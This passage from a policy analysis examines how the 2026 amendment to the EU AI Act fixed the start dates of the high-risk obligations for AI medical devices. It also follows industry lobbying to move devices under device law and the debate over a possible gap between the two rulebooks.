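The tumour program's maker could have worked towards 2 August 2028, the latest possible date, while watching for an earlier decision that would have given it 12 months' notice. That might be enough time to rewrite a risk file or reorganise a quality system, but perhaps not to collect new scans, retrain the program and take it through a notified body. A careful company would therefore have had to start on the data before it knew the date or the standard.

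MedTech Europe's formula would give the company longer and more reliable notice. It would always have two years after the declaration, and it could start work on the data with the standard already available. But until the declaration, it would have no date. If an investor asked in 2026 when the company would need to pay for AI Act certification, the company could only say that it would be two years after the declaration, which might never happen.

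Leaving the start date open could also slow the preparations the declaration depends on. A notified body has more reason to hire AI specialists when it expects applications, and manufacturers have more reason to apply when a deadline is approaching. Without one, each can reasonably wait for the other. A member state that is slow to name its authority would also face less pressure, since its delay could help postpone the obligations for everyone.

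The Commission's backstop would limit this problem, but the obligations might then start before manufacturers could get their products certified. Without a backstop, obligations already in the law might never apply. MedTech Europe had a good reason to include notified bodies in the test, but it could have done so while keeping 2 August 2029 as the latest start date. That would have given its members more predictability than the formula it proposed in March.

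Other industry groups disagreed about whether to have a trigger. Niestadt reports that SME United, which represents small companies, wanted to link the start date to standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, a technology association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred to turn the Commission's two backstops into fixed dates.

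## What became law in 2026 and the dispute over a single rulebook for devices

Parliament and the Council dropped the Commission's trigger and made its two backstop dates fixed. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other AI products. MedTech Europe did not win its other main demand in the negotiation, a single set of rules for AI devices, and is now pursuing it through a revision of the device laws.

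### From the trigger to a fixed date

By February 2026 the member states were already discussing a draft with definite dates. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark supported the change and wanted the relevant guidance at least six months before the obligations began. Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty.

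Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, then began negotiating a common text with the Council and the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Olbrechts (2026), a director at MedTech Europe, warned in an article for the association, *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, that the original obligations would apply if the law was not ready by 2 August 2026. That was true of the Annex III obligations, but device makers had another year. A trilogue on 28 April failed, and the negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III obligations would have started.

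In the recitals, the European Union's lawmakers give the Commission's reasons for a delay: rising costs and delays with standards, guidance and national authorities. They do not explain why they dropped the trigger, so Ireland's comment is probably the best guide to their reasons. They ask the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the obligations will start in August 2028 even if the measures are not ready.

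The Commission's proposal already set 2 August 2028 as the latest start date for device makers, so the change only rules out an earlier start. The maker of the tumour program can now plan its data collection and its application to a notified body around a known date. But the standard for training data may still arrive too late to be useful.

In its June reaction to the deal, MedTech Europe (2026) wrote that the postponement reflected one of its key recommendations. The deal delayed the start date for devices by one year from 2 August 2027. The association's note incorrectly gives the old date as 2 August 2026, which makes the delay look like the two years it had asked for. The legislators adopted neither the 2029 date nor the association's proposal to start two years after a declaration of readiness.

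### Devices first sold before August 2028

The amended Article 111(2) keeps the exemption for older systems until their design changes significantly. Lawmakers accepted the Commission's view that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a hospital buys the first copy of the tumour program on 1 August 2028, the company can keep selling identical copies without AI Act certification. A competitor that launches a similar program on 3 August needs certification before its first sale.

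The extra year therefore extends the exemption to every model launched between August 2027 and August 2028. The rule also gives companies a reason to rush products to market in the summer of 2028 and to hold back improvements afterwards. Retraining the tumour program on more varied scans might make it safer for some patients, but if the retraining counts as a significant design change, the company loses the exemption.

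Relying on the type-and-model rule carries some risk for manufacturers because the rule appears only in recital 39, and a recital can help courts interpret a law but cannot override it. Article 111(2) itself uses the word "systems", and the MDCG had earlier read wording of this kind as referring to individual products.

The legislators kept the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, so older AI products in this group now have two years after the general start instead of three. If public hospitals count as public authorities, that deadline would affect many buyers of tumour software.

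### The argument for one set of rules

In October 2025 BVMed argued for a milder version of the single rulebook, in which the MDR, as the more specific law, would take precedence over the AI Act wherever both cover the same subject. AI requirements without a counterpart in the MDR would still have applied to devices. Parliament had proposed a similar clause when it negotiated the original AI Act. By March 2026 MedTech Europe wanted to go further and move devices from Section A to Section B, where the AI Act's requirements apply to a product only through its own product law.

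In April, Olbrechts made the fullest case for the move. He argued that nobody can separate the AI's risk from the device's, so the same specialists should assess both together, in their clinical context. For example, a company that makes software to look for cancer in tissue samples already has to prove the software's clinical validity and manage its safety throughout its life. In his view, a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat that work without adding a meaningful safety check.

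This is a good argument against a second certification, but the AI Act has never required one, and the amendment keeps the combined assessment under device law. The remaining duplication is smaller. Notified bodies need an additional designation, and manufacturers must work with two sets of definitions and possibly two sets of standards.

Olbrechts also wrote that devices in Section B "would remain fully subject" to the AI Act's relevant requirements. That would be true only after the EU had written equivalent requirements into device law.

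According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the association took its case directly to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, together with COCIR (which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT) and DIGITALEUROPE (the digital industry's association). MedTech Europe also signed joint letters. GRIP's *MedTech Europe among critics of Digital Omnibus talks* reports that 23 industry associations objected in a statement that the Council's changes would add complexity and cost.

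Parliament sided with the industry. According to Health Action International, two of its committees had proposed deleting Section A, which would have affected other product laws as well as the MDR and IVDR. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the position it adopted on 26 March, deletes the Commission's recitals on notified bodies for Section A products. Those recitals would have had no purpose without Section A. The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules for medical devices, and it prevailed in May. MedTech Europe wrote the same day that this was not the outcome it had sought.

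### What device makers got instead

AI that a manufacturer builds into a larger product is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and the first concession narrows that term. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone.

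That exception matters a great deal in medicine. Software that shortens a scan by reconstructing the image from less data could be called performance optimisation, but it remains a safety component if an error could hide a tumour. Software that schedules a scanner's appointments is now clearly outside the definition of a safety component. The change does not help the tumour program, because it is a medical device in its own right.

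The second concession, a new Article 2(13), may matter more. It allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act duties where a law in Section A protects people equally well or better. The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027, specifying the products, duties and conditions. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection.

Risk management is an obvious candidate for limits, since device law already requires a continuous process. Automatic logging is a poor candidate because the MDR has no equivalent. The result could come close to what BVMed wanted, except that the Commission would decide which duties to limit and the MDR would not take precedence automatically. Hospitals' own duties would stay in any case, because most of them are in Article 26, which the Commission's power does not cover.

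Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. If the Commission uses all the time it has, the maker of the tumour program might not know until February 2028 which duties it can drop for August.

The lawmakers also responded to the complaint that the two laws might require different methods. The Commission has to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting AI Act compliance into existing risk and quality systems. It must also ask the standards bodies to write standards that help companies comply with both laws. These would build on the AI Act's own harmonised standards, most of which were still unfinished in October 2026, so they may come too late for the first devices. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies have to accept it.

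The final law also includes the European Commission's single application for notified bodies. It adds that the authority that designates a body under device law will handle the application, unless the member state names another authority. That could help in countries that have been slow to choose an authority for the AI Act.

The transitional rule for existing notified bodies looks less helpful than it did in the proposal. According to recital 18, bodies designated under device law may assess AI products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the obligations start. To certify devices after that, a body seems to need full designation under the AI Act.

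### The exemption for machinery

The regulation moves the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, a change that medical devices were refused. Makers of AI-controlled machines will therefore find their AI requirements in machinery law. MedTech Europe attributes the move to sustained pressure from Germany. The official reasons are possible overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and "the specific nature of machinery". MedTech Europe had complained of the same kind of overlap for medical devices, and the recitals do not explain why it justifies the move for machinery but not for devices.

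To avoid a gap, the lawmakers obliged the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, along with the Act's rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own obligations start for other products. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

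The provisions to be copied do not include the duties of organisations that use AI systems. If the EU later moved medical devices on the same terms, manufacturers would keep most of their obligations, but hospitals would no longer have to monitor the tumour program under the AI Act.

### The revision of the device laws

The European Commission had proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B before the trilogues began. The change is in one article of its proposed revision of the MDR and IVDR, published on 16 December 2025, less than four weeks after a Digital Omnibus that left devices in Section A. Most of the proposal aims to make certification cheaper and more predictable. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls the move of the two laws to Section B "disruptive".

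In *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?*, Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026) explain that the Commission would then have to set AI requirements under the MDR and IVDR through implementing acts that take the AI Act's requirements into account. This would give it more freedom than it has for machinery, where its acts must reflect those requirements. Parliament would also have less control, because it can block a delegated act but not an implementing act.

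| | Medical devices, 2026 law | Machinery, 2026 law | Medical devices, proposed revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in Annex I | Section A | Section B | Section B |
| Source of AI requirements | AI Act | Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts | MDR and IVDR, through implementing acts |
| Start of AI requirements | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 | Depends on the implementing acts |
| Duties of users such as hospitals | In the AI Act | Not among the provisions to be copied | Depends on the final text |

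Companies would face this change while still adapting to the current device laws. The transition to the MDR ends on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on a device's risk class, and some diagnostic tests have until the end of 2029. The AI Act's start date falls between these deadlines. A company could spend 2027 preparing the tumour program for the AI Act and then learn that the program's AI requirements will come from device law instead. Much of the company's work on data and testing would still be useful, but it might have to rewrite the documentation.

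MedTech Europe (2026) supported the revision's overall direction on 5 May but asked for targeted changes. Two days later, after losing in the trilogue, it called the revision "the critical vehicle" for its demand.

Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The committee also appears to have kept the move to Section B, since the TÜV-Verband criticised exemptions from the AI Act when it responded to the vote that day. The Council, which refused the same move seven months earlier, must also agree to the revision.

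### The risk of a gap between the two regimes

The TÜV-Verband represents Germany's technical inspection companies. Its press release of 30 September, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), warned of a "sector exit" from the AI Act through the device reform. The association timed the warning for a meeting of EU health ministers in Dublin, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *TÜV-Verband warnt vor schwächeren KI-Vorgaben*. In December it added that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

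Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest in how many the law requires. It has less at stake in the move to Section B, because notified bodies would still assess AI devices under the MDR and IVDR. Groups that do not sell certification have raised similar objections.

The scholars writing for Health Action International objected in March to Parliament's version of the move. They argued that the safeguards would depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of when these would arrive or what they would cover. They also doubted that the move would simplify anything, because the EU would have to rebuild the same protections sector by sector, and the results could differ. They thought the uncertainty could even slow the adoption of medical AI, because hospitals and patients need to trust it first.

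In July, the German Medical Association (2026) proposed that the move take effect only once specific new rules apply, both for devices that contain AI and for the use of AI systems. Otherwise, it warned, there could be a period when the AI Act no longer covers devices and nothing has replaced it. If the move took effect in early 2028 and the new requirements a year later, the tumour program could go on sale in between without automatic logging or a full check of its training data. Because the condition includes rules on use, it would also cover hospitals' duties, which the machinery model leaves out.

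MedTech Europe's Olbrechts called the fear of a period in which neither regime clearly applies "legitimate" and wrote, "We share that concern." He wants the Commission to quickly add specific AI requirements, with clear application dates, to Annex I of the MDR and IVDR, which contains their safety and performance requirements. He also wants investment in notified bodies, since not all of them have the necessary AI expertise.

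This reply depends on the EU acting quickly, but MedTech Europe had spent the previous year arguing for a delay because standards, guidance and designations were late. Another round of rule-making could easily run late. The German Medical Association's condition would be safer for patients, because devices would stay under the AI Act until the replacement was ready. It would also add little burden for manufacturers if the Commission worked as quickly as Olbrechts hopes.
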